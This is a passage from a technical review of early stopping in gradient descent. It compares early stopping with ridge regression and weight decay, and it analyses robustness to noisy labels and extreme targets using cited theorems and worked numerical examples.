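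Wu and colleagues proved that for every ridge penalty λ, there is a stopping time t at which the expected excess risk is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The proof uses t = 1/λ unless the noise would overwhelm even ridge regression, in which case training stops before the first step and the model predicts zero. The result requires light-tailed inputs, a linear true function, and a signal that exceeds the noise by no more than a fixed factor. The noise only needs a finite variance, because the risk is averaged over it. The constant depends on the inputs and the signal-to-noise limit, and it can be larger than 1.69.

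Ridge regression can be much worse than early stopping when the signal lies in the strong directions. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with noise of variance one. One direction has eigenvalue 1 and true weight 1, and 1,000 others have eigenvalue 0.01 and true weight zero. The best stopping time is about t = 5, when training has fitted 99% of the strong direction and 5% of the noise in each weak one. The expected squared prediction error on the training inputs is then 0.00038. The best ridge penalty, about 0.05, fits 95% of the strong direction and 17% of the noise in each weak one, and its error is 0.0051, about 13 times as large. A weaker penalty would fit more of the signal and more of the noise.

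This weakness of ridge regression is known as saturation. According to Wu and colleagues, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto noticed in 2007 that gradient descent might avoid it, but they could compare only the upper bounds available at the time. Wu and colleagues worked out the actual rates when the i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−a). A second parameter, r, describes how strongly the signal concentrates in the leading directions. Early stopping attains the best possible excess risk for every r, of order

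$$n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$$

Ridge regression matches this rate up to r = 1, but for larger r its worst-case risk shrinks no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)). With a = 2, r = 4 and a million examples, ignoring constants, the risk is about 0.000002 at the first rate and 0.000016 for ridge regression.

Stark and Steinberger study the case that suits ridge regression best, in which the true weights are random and favour no direction. If there are p weights and their expected squared length is τ², the penalty λ* = σ²p/(τ²n) makes ridge regression the best possible estimator. It fits the ideal share s/(s + λ*) in every direction, where s is the eigenvalue for that direction. A stopping time can match this share for only one eigenvalue, so early stopping is strictly worse except in trivial cases, such as when all the positive eigenvalues are equal.

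Under this assumption, however, stopping at t = 1/λ* gives at most 1.21 times the error of the best ridge fit, because the ratio of the two errors never exceeds 1.21 in any direction. If half the directions have eigenvalue 0.5λ* and the other half 5λ*, the average squared error of the weights at the best stopping time is only about 3% higher than with the best ridge fit.

The two papers are consistent because Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, while Stark and Steinberger count any difference as a failure to reach the optimum. Stark and Steinberger point out that their results no longer hold if the true weights line up with the leading eigenvector, which is where saturation hurts ridge most. If both methods are well tuned, early stopping's error is at most a constant factor larger than ridge's, whereas ridge's error can be larger than early stopping's by a factor that grows with the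 number of examples.

Explicit penalties have a practical advantage over early stopping because they can remove the need to find a stopping time. Without a penalty, the error typically falls and then rises again, so the stopping time matters. Stark and Steinberger show that gradient descent with a penalty of at least λ* keeps improving with every step. They estimate λ* from the training data with roughly as much computation as one ridge fit.

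### When stopping cannot help

Wu and colleagues also found a problem on which gradient descent does far worse than one pass of SGD, whatever the stopping time. The model has at least n² weights. All the signal is in one direction with variance n^(−0.9), and the many other directions each have very little variance but a combined variance of about 1. Gradient descent can then use directions that carry no signal to fit part of every training target.

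The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n. This leaves a share of roughly n^(−0.1) of the signal unfitted, even without noise and however long training lasts. With a million examples, ignoring constants, the excess risk is at least 0.06, compared with about 0.00001 for single-pass SGD. SGD sees each example only once, and what it has memorised in the weak directions hardly affects its prediction on a new example, so it keeps correcting the strong direction.

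This problem is closely related to harmless interpolation, where many weak directions also fit what the main ones do not. Wu and colleagues prove that early stopping is at most a constant factor worse than SGD when the eigenvalues decay quickly and smoothly, for example like i^(−a) with a above 1.

### Stopping time as localisation

The same trade-off between bias and noise gives a stopping rule. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived one for kernel regression that needs no held-out data. If the true function has norm at most 1, the signal left unfitted at time t adds at most about 1/t to the squared error. The fitted noise adds about one unit of variance, divided by n, for each direction that training has largely fitted. In the form given in *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018), for noise of variance one and without constants,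 training stops at the first t for which

$$\frac1t \;<\; \frac1n\sum_{i}\min\{1,\ t\,s_i\}$$

With r² = 1/t, the two sides are equal at the fixed point that sets the error rate in localisation, so training time controls the size of the neighbourhood whose complexity matters. For 10,000 examples and eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the rule stops training at about t = 290, where the sum is about 34 and the squared error is of order 0.003. With a million examples, it stops training at about t = 6,300, where the squared error is of order 0.00016.

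Raskutti and colleagues proved that their rule attains the best possible rates for several kernel types, including those for smooth functions. In simulations, it compared well with stopping based on held-out data. In *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, Averyanov (2020) proved similar guarantees for a rule that compares the training residuals with the noise level. In *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*, Wei, Yang and Wainwright (2017) extended the link with localisation to a broad class of losses, including those used by the classification methods AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

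Standard localisation arguments do not fit early stopping well. They assume that the fitted function belongs to a fixed class and has a lower training loss than the best function in that class. Gradient descent has no such constraint, so by the time its training loss is low enough, the weights may already be outside the class. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020), in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, avoid this problem by tracking the distance to any chosen target weights w′. If R(w) is the average squared residual and ‖f_w − f_w′‖ₙ is the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the training inputs, then under gradient flow

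$$-\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\|w_t-w'\|^2}{2} \;=\; R(w_t)-R(w')+\|f_{w_t}-f_{w'}\|_n^2$$

As long as the right-hand side is positive, the weights move closer to w′, so they stay within a ball around w′ whose radius is their initial distance from it. The right-hand side cannot remain above a small number ε for long, because the distance cannot fall below zero. If the weights start at zero, the right-hand side drops to ε by time ‖w′‖²/ε, and training should stop when it does. The training loss of the stopped function is then at most the training loss of w′, minus the squared difference between the two functions, plus ε.

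This margin does the work of localisation. To fit noise with a function far from f_w′, training would need to lower the loss by more than the squared difference. The relevant measure is the offset Rademacher complexity of the differences g between functions in the ball and f_w′:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\sigma_i\, g(x_i)-c\,g(x_i)^2\big)$$

Here the σᵢ are random signs and c is a positive constant. For large g the negative term outweighs the first, so there is no need to choose a radius. In the earlier example with 100 weights and 10,000 examples, this complexity is about 0.01 for c = 1, the same order as the localised excess risk.

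The resulting bound on the average excess risk requires bounded predictions and targets, but the true function need not belong to the model. If predictions are at most 1 in magnitude, raising the limit on the targets from 1 to 1,000 makes the bound for a linear class about 150,000 times as large. The ideal stopping time also depends on w′, which is unknown in practice.

### Other ways of measuring distance

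Vaškevičius and colleagues' argument also covers mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that can measure distance in other ways, each of which favours different solutions. In one simulation with 200 noisy training examples, where only ten of the 100 true weights were non-zero, a version of mirror descent that favours sparse weights reached a minimum excess risk almost ten times lower than that of gradient descent. Early stopping limits capacity in both cases, but the optimiser determines which functions training reaches first.

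Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2026), in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression*, compared stopped mirror descent with least squares under an explicit constraint on the weights. With Gaussian noise of variance one and a suitable measure of distance, the squared error at the best stopping time is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{2r_0^2}{n}+\frac{4\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon$$

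where ε is again a small tolerance. The radius r₀ comes from a fixed-point condition much like the earlier one, but with Gaussian noise in place of random signs. Explicitly constrained least squares has a bound of the same form.

With a million weights, 10,000 examples and a limit of 1 on the sum of the weights' absolute values, the new bound is about 0.03, ignoring constants, while an earlier bound for stopped mirror descent is about 0.5. However, the worst-case error that the general comparison allows for early stopping is at least 84 times that of constrained least squares. The two methods had similar errors in simulations, so much of this factor probably comes from the proof. The result applies only to errors at the training inputs, and the best stopping time depends on the unknown true function and the noise.

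### Smooth convex losses

Some of the link with ridge regression survives for any smooth convex loss f, even without formulas for the path of the weights. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, start from an inequality that holds after T steps of gradient descent from zero, for any comparison weights z, provided the learning rate η is small enough:

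$$f(w_T)-f(z)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\eta T}\Big(\|z\|^2-\|w_T-z\|^2\Big)$$

The proof shows that each step reduces the squared distance to z by at least 2η(f(w_T) − f(z)), then sums these reductions over all T steps.

Setting z to zero gives an explicit limit on capacity. If the loss is never negative, then

$$\|w_T\|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\eta T\,f(0)}$$

For squared loss and targets of size 1, f(0) is 0.5, so stopping at ηT = 100 limits the length of the weights to 10. Clipping at c = 5 gives a looser limit of ηcT = 500. If one target in 100 has size 1,000, the limit from stopping rises to about 1,000 under squared loss, but only to about 100 under a Huber loss with τ = 5.

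The inequality also shows how close the stopped weights are to a ridge solution. Let z minimise f plus the penalty ‖z‖²/(2ηT). Because the penalty adds curvature, the penalised loss at w_T exceeds its minimum by at least ‖w_T − z‖²/(2ηT). Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$\|w_T-z\|\;\le\;\frac{\|w_T\|}{\sqrt2}$$

The angle between the stopped weights and the ridge weights is at most 45 degrees, and the stopped weights are between 0.59 and 3.41 times as long as the ridge weights (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*). These limits are loose, but they hold for any data.

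Paik and colleagues also derived risk bounds for linear, logistic and Poisson regression. For a model with d weights, their bounds on excess risk are of order √(d/n) for both early stopping and ridge regression, with a constant twice as large for ridge. This is the slower rate, obtained without localisation. The proofs assume light-tailed noise, except for a separate argument for Poisson regression. In their experiments, the two methods gave similar risks in both underparameterised and overparameterised models.

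### Logistic regression after the labels are separated

An overparameterised linear classifier can usually classify all its training examples correctly. When it does, gradient descent on the logistic loss increases the norm of the weights without limit, because scaling them up always reduces the training loss. The direction of the weights approaches the one with the largest margin between the classes.

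A larger weight norm also increases the loss on misclassified new examples. Suppose a classifier gives every new example a score of magnitude k and picks the wrong class for 5% of them. Its average logistic loss is 0.36 at k = 1, 0.20 at k = 3, 0.50 at k = 10 and 5.0 at k = 100. Accuracy is 95% throughout, but at k = 100 the predicted probabilities are far too close to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues studied high-dimensional data whose labels follow a logistic model, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. They proved that the excess logistic risk approaches zero with early stopping but grows without limit if training continues to convergence. Early stopping also needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while any classifier that fits all the training labels, even one chosen for its large margin, needs exponentially many.

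### From linear models to networks

If a network's Jacobian stayed constant during training, the network would behave like a linear model with the Jacobian as its input, and the formulas for gradient flow would apply. In practice the Jacobian changes, so the share that training has fitted can depend on the targets.

The earlier network f = w₁w₂x shows how. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the only training example has x = 1 and target y. Under gradient flow on half the squared residual, the prediction q follows

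$$\frac{dq}{dt}=2q\,(y-q)$$

The network reaches half the target at t = 2.3 for y = 1 and at t = 0.35 for y = 10. A linear model takes the same time to reach half of any target. In this network, a larger target makes the weights grow faster, which enlarges the Jacobian and speeds up training further. A stopping time that limits capacity for ordinary targets may therefore come too late for an extreme one.

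When there is no formula for the implicit penalty, one can try to estimate it from trained weights. Rudoler and colleagues tested their method on a linear regression with ten weights and 1,000 examples, stopping training early, after 500 steps. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 unknown entries, but one trained model provides only ten equations. Training on ten separate datasets gave them enough equations to recover the matrix.

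They also fitted a simpler penalty, with one strength per weight, to a single trained model. The fitted penalty did not match the theoretical matrix, but training to convergence with it produced the same weights as early stopping. Reproducing one set of weights is therefore not enough to identify the penalty. When they fitted a single strength for all the weights, it fell as training continued, in close agreement with theory.

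In deep networks trained with known penalties on absolute and squared weights, the method recovered moderate penalty strengths accurately. It was less accurate for very weak penalties, which had too little effect on the gradients, and for very strong ones, which pushed many weights close to zero, where the two penalties are hard to tell apart.

The results were less clear for dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. In linear models, dropout is theoretically linked to a squared-weight penalty. In networks trained on handwritten digits, however, such a penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient, and retraining with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. A formula that is correct for linear models can therefore describe the same technique poorly in a deep network. Rudoler and colleagues tested early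 stopping directly only in the linear model.

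## Early stopping when some targets are extremely wrong

Early stopping works well against wrong class labels, which can only be wrong by a limited amount, but numerical targets can be wrong by any amount. Under squared loss, stopping at a fixed time reduces the effect of every error by the same factor, so a large enough error still ruins the fit.

### Wrong labels among similar examples

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a wide network can ignore wrong labels early in training. Their training inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of similar size, with every input within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster share one true label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least γ apart. In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the training labels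 come from a wrong class. The network has one layer of k smooth hidden units. Up to constants in the first two conditions, the theorem requires

$$k\;\gtrsim\;\frac{K^2\|C\|^4}{\lambda^4},\qquad \varepsilon_0\;\lesssim\;\frac{\gamma\lambda^2}{K^2},\qquad \rho\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{8}$$

where C is the matrix of cluster centres and λ measures how well the network can tell the centres apart. If λ is a constant, the required width lies between K² and K⁴, however many training examples there are.

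After at most order K gradient descent steps, the network's output is closest to the true label for every input within ε₀ of a centre, including the mislabelled training examples. Inputs in the same cluster have nearly the same Jacobian, so early steps move their predictions together towards the cluster's average label. With two classes at −1 and 1, the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels. A cluster whose true label is 1 then has an average label of at least 0.5, which is closer to 1 than to −1.

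To fit a wrong label, the network must produce very different outputs for two almost identical inputs. Li and colleagues proved that this requires moving the weights a distance of order γ/ε₀ from their starting values, whereas the early fit requires only about √(K/λ). For γ = 2, ε₀ = 0.01, K = 10 and λ = 1, these distances are 200 and about 3, ignoring constants.

In experiments, a network with 4.8 million weights trained on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. After 200 passes through the data, it fitted even the wrong labels almost perfectly. With early stopping, it predicted the true label for nearly all the training images, even when half the labels had been replaced by random ones. On CIFAR-10, the losses for correct and wrong labels were largely separate when 30% of labels were random, but overlapped at 50%.

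### Which labels networks fit first

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the order of learning on MNIST, with ten runs of 200 passes for each noise level. Every wrong label was a random incorrect digit.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images classified correctly after 5 passes | Best test accuracy | Passes until best | Passes until half the wrong labels are memorised | Final test accuracy |
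|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

None of these runs reached 99.9% training accuracy, so test accuracy fell before the networks fully interpolated the training data. Stopping when the training loss levelled off was far too late. Stopping then or training for all 200 passes lowered test accuracy by 12 to 66 percentage points.

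Language models can learn in the same order. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on four-digit addition with some wrong answers first predicted the correct sums for the mislabelled examples, with accuracy near 100% by step 4,000, and only later memorised the wrong answers. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small convolutional network trained with 10% of the labels flipped. The network's accuracy on the flipped labels fell to zero before it rose.

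Networks can also fit wrong labels faster than correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a slight difference of this kind from the start of training in two-layer networks learning to add numbers modulo 113. A three-layer network on MNIST showed the same pattern. Both experiments used the whole training set at every step. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one. The addition networks still learned the rule even with 80% wrong labels, since keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights gave almost perfect test accuracy. Early stopping would not have found this solution, because it required separating the rule from the wrong labels the network had memorised alongside it.

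### Test error that falls twice

With noisy labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and falls again during training. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain this pattern as the sum of several U-shaped curves. In a linear model, the error from each direction falls as training fits the signal and rises as it fits the noise. If training fits some directions much faster than others, the curves reach their minima at different times.

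In one of Heckel and Yilmaz's examples, two directions have the same amount of signal and each contributes 2.25 to the excess risk before training, but training fits one 44 times as fast as the other. Suppose fully fitting the noise adds 3 in each direction. The excess risk then starts at 4.5, falls to 3.5 after 11 steps, rises to 4.8 after about 90, falls to 4.3 after about 500 and then climbs to 6. Raising the slow direction's learning rate 44-fold makes both directions reach their lowest risk at the same step, which lowers the best excess risk to 2.6. Heckel and Yilmaz also adjusted the learning rates of different layers in two convolutional networks, which removed the second fall and improved the result of early stopping.

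A common rule is to stop when validation error has risen for a while, which usually selects the first low point. In the wider image classifiers tested in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), that point was better than the end of training with 10% random labels but worse with 2.5% to 5%. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) links the rise in error to worsening internal features and the later fall to updates that mostly fit the noisy labels. Without label noise, neither the rise nor the fall occurred.

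### The effect of an error of 1,000

Suppose one cluster in Li and colleagues' setting has 100 examples with a true target of 1, but one training target is 1,000. The cluster's average training target is then 10.99, so early training moves all 100 predictions towards that value. Their theorem excludes this case because it assumes every label is between −1 and 1.

The problem is general. For a linear or kernel model trained from zero with squared loss, and a stopping time t fixed in advance, the fitted values are

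$$\hat y = H_t\, y$$

where the matrix Hₜ depends only on the inputs and t. Its eigenvalues are the fitted shares 1 − e^(−ts) from the previous section. If a bad target has a weight of 0.01 in some prediction, an error of 1,000 moves that prediction by 10, and an error of 10,000 moves it by 100.

The average weight of a target in its own prediction is the sum of the fitted shares divided by n. In the earlier example, with n = 10,000 and eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, training stopped at t = 290. The shares then add up to about 30, so the average weight is 0.003. An error of 1,000 in one target typically moves its own prediction by 3 and adds about 0.17 to the mean squared error over the training inputs, whereas the stopping rule is meant to achieve about 0.003. An exact fit would add 100. Early stopping therefore reduces the added error almost 600-fold, but with either method, a target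 error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much.

Deep networks may do worse, since a larger target can speed up its own fitting, as it did in the network with two weights.

### What finite variance still guarantees

If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error it causes at the training inputs is σ² times the sum of the squared shares, divided by n. This error depends on the noise distribution only through its variance, so bounds on average risk still hold for heavy-tailed noise with finite variance. In the example, the squared shares add up to about 17, so the expected squared error is about 0.0017 when σ² = 1.

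But this average can be a poor description of nearly every training run. Suppose the noise is +1,000 or −1,000 once in a million draws and zero otherwise, so its variance is 1. About 99% of training sets with 10,000 examples contain no error, and the other 1% contain one, which adds about 0.17, a hundred times the average.

Fan and colleagues note the same distinction for linear regression. When the variance is finite, least squares converges as fast as its robust alternatives, but only the robust methods have an exponentially small probability of a large error.

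Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, worked out the confidence level for kernel ridge regression when the noise has at least three finite moments. The best possible convergence rates survive, with the same penalty as for light-tailed noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the contribution of the noise is proportional to the larger of

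$$\left(\frac{Q}{\delta\, n^{q-1}}\right)^{1/q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(6c_q/\delta)}{n}}$$

where Q bounds the q-th moment and c_q is a constant. The second term is what light-tailed noise would give. Taking Q, σ and c_q as 1, these are the numbers of examples needed before the second term dominates:

| Failure probability δ | 3 finite moments | 4 finite moments |
|---|---|---|
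| One in a thousand | 1,500 | 13 |
| One in a million | 260 million | 4,100 |

Mollenhauer and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other spectral methods, a family that includes early-stopped gradient descent.

If the errors in the targets have infinite variance, the model's expected squared error is infinite, but its typical squared error can still be small. For a tail index of 1.5, the squared errors of n targets add up to about n^(4/3). In the example, ignoring constants, this gives the model a typical squared error of 0.04 with early stopping and 22 with an exact fit.

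### Stopping with a limit on each gradient

In an overparameterised model, neither a robust loss nor early stopping limits the influence of an example by itself, but the two together do.

With per-sample clipping at c and all n examples in each batch, one example's direct contribution to the weights over T steps, with t = ηT, is at most

$$\frac{\eta\,c\,T}{n}=\frac{c\,t}{n}$$

For c = 5, t = 290 and n = 10,000, this limit is 0.145. For an input of length 1.3, the average in the example, the bad target's direct contribution changes the prediction for its own input by at most 0.19, whether the error is 1,000 or a million. That contribution alone would take until about t = 1.6 million to fit an error of 1,000. With λ = 1/t, the limit has the same form as Christmann and Steinwart's bound for penalised kernel regression.

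A bad example also has an indirect effect, because moving the weights changes the other examples' residuals and therefore their gradients. By the earlier stability argument, replacing one example in a linear model still moves the weights by at most 2ct/n, including this indirect effect.

In a network, the indirect effect can be much larger. If the curvature of the other examples' losses is at most L, the difference between two runs can grow by a factor of up to e^(Lt), and the bound becomes

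$$\frac{2c}{nL}\left(e^{Lt}-1\right)$$

For L = 1, c = 5, t = 5 and n = 10,000, the direct effect is at most 0.005 and the total effect is at most 0.15. At t = 20, the bound on the total effect is about 485,000, far looser than the path-length limit of 2ct = 200. The guarantee for networks is therefore useful only when training is short or curvature is very low.

Guo, Hu and Shi combined a robust loss with early stopping in kernel regression. As Guo, Christmann and Shi (2023), in *Optimality of Robust Online Learning*, describe it, the method multiplies each residual r in the gradient by a weight that depends on r²/τ², where τ sets the scale. With the Welsch loss, the weighted residual is proportional to

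$$r\,e^{-r^2/(2\tau^2)}$$

For τ = 5, residuals of 1, 5 and 20 contribute 0.98, 3.03 and 0.007, and a residual of 1,000 contributes practically nothing. With a suitable scale and stopping time, the method attains the best possible convergence rates. *Kernel-based maximum correntropy criterion with gradient descent method* (Hu, 2020) obtained nearly optimal rates for a closely related method. *Generalization Analysis of Distributed Kernel-based Robust Gradient Descent Algorithms* (Meng, Mao and Guo, 2026) extended the approach to data split across several machines.

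These rates are only weak evidence of robustness. Both Meng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues assume that all targets lie within a fixed range, where squared loss also attains optimal rates. Their proofs therefore show that a robust loss need not slow learning, but not how well it protects against unbounded errors. The required scale τ can also be very large. For a single pass through a million examples with the Welsch loss and a fairly smooth true function, Guo and colleagues' bound requires τ of about 1,000, ignoring constants. A residual of 1,000 would then keep 61% of the influence it would have under squared loss. Meng and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to targets with finite moments. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) points out that the learning rates of other robust kernel methods get worse as the moment assumptions weaken.

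For networks, *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) passes each example's loss through a concave function whose slope is 1 for small losses and falls to zero as the loss grows. If the slope falls as one over the fourth root of the loss, a residual of 1,000 still contributes about 38 to the gradient under squared loss, and a residual of 10,000 about 119. To keep each example's contribution bounded, the slope must fall at least as fast as one over the square root of the loss.

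Other methods change the update instead. *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (Holland and Ikeda, 2017) replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate at every step and gives high-probability bounds on the excess risk. *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (2023) uses sign gradient descent, where each coefficient moves by a fixed amount per step however large the gradient is. The stopping time therefore limits how far each coefficient can move.

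### Choosing when to stop

For class labels, stopping at the lowest validation error works even if the validation labels are noisy. If 40% of them are random incorrect digits, a classifier with true accuracy a matches a fraction 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)/9 of the labels. This is 57% for a = 0.95 and 41% for a = 0.65, and 500 validation examples are easily enough to detect the difference.

Squared error is much less reliable for choosing when to stop. Suppose one of 100 validation examples has a wrong target of 1,000. At an early stopping time, the model predicts 0 for that example, and the other 99 residuals are 1. Later, it predicts 1 for that example, and the other residuals are 2. The total squared error falls from 1,000,099 to 998,397, so this criterion favours the later model even though its predictions are worse on the other 99 examples.

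| Validation score | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 10,001 | 9,984 |
| Mean Huber loss, τ = 5 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Median squared error | 1 | 4 |
| Median of ten block averages of squared error | 1 | 4 |

The later model has the lower mean squared error because changing a single prediction by 1 affects the error more than doubling the other 99 residuals. The problem is in the validation score, so training with a robust loss would not fix it.

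Comparing the models example by example helps. The difference between the squared errors of predictions f and g is (f − g)(f + g − 2y), which grows linearly with the target y, while each squared error grows with y². If the predictions are bounded and the targets have finite variance, the average difference has finite variance too, even when each model's own validation score does not. The average difference can still be badly wrong on one validation set. In the example, the later model's squared error is higher by 3 on 99 examples and lower by 1,999 on one, so the average difference is −17, while the median of ten block averages is 3.

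Robust scores have their own weaknesses. The median squared error ignores how badly a model does on almost half the examples. Median-of-means fails if half the blocks contain bad examples, so a validation set with ten bad examples needs at least 21 blocks to be safe. A Huber score with a fixed τ can rank the wrong model first when large values are genuine. With the asymmetric noise from the earlier Huber example, it would score a prediction of −0.996 better than the true mean of zero.

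Hu and Lei (2022), in *Early Stopping for Iterative Regularization with General Loss Functions*, proved that for convex losses, including Huber's, cross-validation can choose the stopping time with almost no reduction in the convergence rate. But they assume that all targets lie between −B and B, and they cap the final predictions at the same limits, so the result does not cover validation sets with unbounded errors.

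The validation-free stopping rule of Raskutti and colleagues depends on the noise variance. In the example with 10,000 examples and noise of variance one, a single error of 1,000 raises the estimated variance from 1 to about 101, so the rule stops training at about t = 14 instead of 290. Stopping earlier is sensible for squared loss, because the bad target adds only about 0.03 to the squared error at t = 14, compared with 0.17 at t = 290. But with per-sample clipping, the rule would stop training far too early, while the model could still safely learn more. A noise estimate based on the median absolute residual would hardly change, which would keep the stopping time near 290.

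## Weight decay alone and combined with clipping

With squared loss, weight decay behaves much like early stopping. It limits capacity but does not bound the influence of an extreme target. Combining it with clipping bounds the size of the weights, whatever the data. How much that bound matters in modern networks is less clear, because many of them compute the same function when most of their weights are rescaled.

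### When decay is a penalty

Weight decay is equivalent to the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² under plain SGD, but not under Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient, λw, by the running average √v of recent gradient sizes, along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps the decay separate. Leaving out momentum, the two updates are

$$w-\eta\,\frac{g+\lambda w}{\sqrt v}\ \ \text{(penalty)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt v}\ \ \text{(decay)}$$

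If λ = 0.001 and two weights of size 1 have √v equal to 0.1 and 10, the penalty shrinks them by 0.01η and 0.0001η per step, while decay shrinks both by 0.001η. An extreme gradient that raises √v a hundredfold therefore reduces the penalty's effect on that weight a hundredfold, but does not affect decay.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, compared the two on image classifiers and found that decay gave better test accuracy wherever they differ. They point out that decay is still approximately equivalent to a penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by its √v. The equivalence is not exact because v changes during training.

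### One extreme target under squared loss

Suppose 99 examples have input (1, 0) and target 1, and one has input (0, 1) and a wrong target Y. A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) can fit all 100 exactly, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = Y. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.1 to the average squared loss gives

$$w_1=\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.1}=0.91,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.01\,Y}{0.01+0.1}=\frac{Y}{11}$$

The penalty does limit capacity, because the model fits only about 9% of the bad target. But the fitted value still grows in proportion to the target, from 91 for a target of 1,000 to about 91,000 for a target of a million. For the summed loss, Rudoler and colleagues write the penalised solution as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is linear in the targets for any λ.

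A stronger penalty shrinks w₁ too much. Reducing w₂ to 1 when Y is 1,000 takes a λ of about 10, which also reduces w₁ to 0.09, because the penalty applies to both weights regardless of which targets are wrong.

### The limit on the weights

Clipping each gradient at τ before adding it to the decayed weights changes this. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|\;\le\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,\|w_t\|+\eta\tau$$

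If ‖wₜ‖ is at most τ/λ, so is the right-hand side, and the weights never leave the ball of that radius. If they start outside the ball, each step multiplies their distance from it by at most 1 − ηλ. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight norm either ends up at most 10 or approaches 10 from above. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved this for updates bounded in any norm. The proof makes no assumption about the loss or the noise, so the bound holds even if the gradients have infinite variance.

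If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is small, their norm after training time t is at most (τ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Early in training this bound is about τt, the path-length bound for clipping alone. Weight decay makes the bound level off after a time of about 1/λ, which is 10,000 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

To keep the weights bounded, the decay has to be separate from the clipping. If the penalty is part of the loss and the optimiser clips g + λw as a whole, λw has almost no effect when g is huge, and a run of such gradients in the same direction can lengthen the weights by ητ per step without limit. The clipping also has to limit the length of every step. In *Regularized Gradient Clipping Provably Trains Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, Tucat and Mukherjee (2024) use clipping that always multiplies the gradient by at least a fixed factor δ, so steps can still be arbitrarily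 long. With δ = 0.001, a gradient of length one million gives a step of 1,000η. They prove that their method, without decay, fits any training data exactly under squared loss if the network is wide enough, which would include fitting a target that is wrong by 1,000.

### Batch clipping, per-sample clipping and an explicit constraint

Full-batch training settles at these weights in the two-weight example, with λ = 0.1 and τ = 1. The last row gives the weights that minimise squared loss under the explicit constraint ‖w‖ ≤ 10, without decay.

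| Method | w₁, w₂ for Y = 1,000 | w₁, w₂ for Y = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay only | 0.91, 91 | 0.91, 90,909 |
| Decay and batch clipping | 0.50, 9.99 | 0.001, 10.0 |
| Decay and per-sample clipping | 0.91, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.10 |
| Explicit constraint | 0.50, 9.99 | 0.001, 10.0 |

Batch clipping keeps the weight norm within 10, but the bad example accounts for almost all of it and the 99 good examples lose their effect. The explicit constraint has the same result. Limiting the size of the weights therefore doesn't limit the influence of a single example.

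Per-sample clipping limits both. The bad example can contribute at most 1/100 to the gradient for w₂, and weight decay balances that contribution at w₂ = 0.1, however wrong the target is. Without decay, per-sample clipping would only slow the fit, and w₂ would eventually reach Y.

For any linear model with squared loss, replacing one of n examples moves the settled weights by at most

$$\frac{2\tau}{\lambda n}$$

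This follows because per-sample clipping amounts to using convex Huber losses, decay adds curvature λ in every direction, and the replacement changes the average gradient by at most 2τ/n. For τ = 5, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.01. This bound, like the one for penalised kernel regression, does not grow with training time, whereas the bound for clipping with early stopping does. In a deep network, the loss can curve downwards by more than λ, in which case only the limit on the norm is guaranteed.

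### The Frank–Wolfe reading

The match between batch clipping and the explicit constraint is exact. The update is the same as

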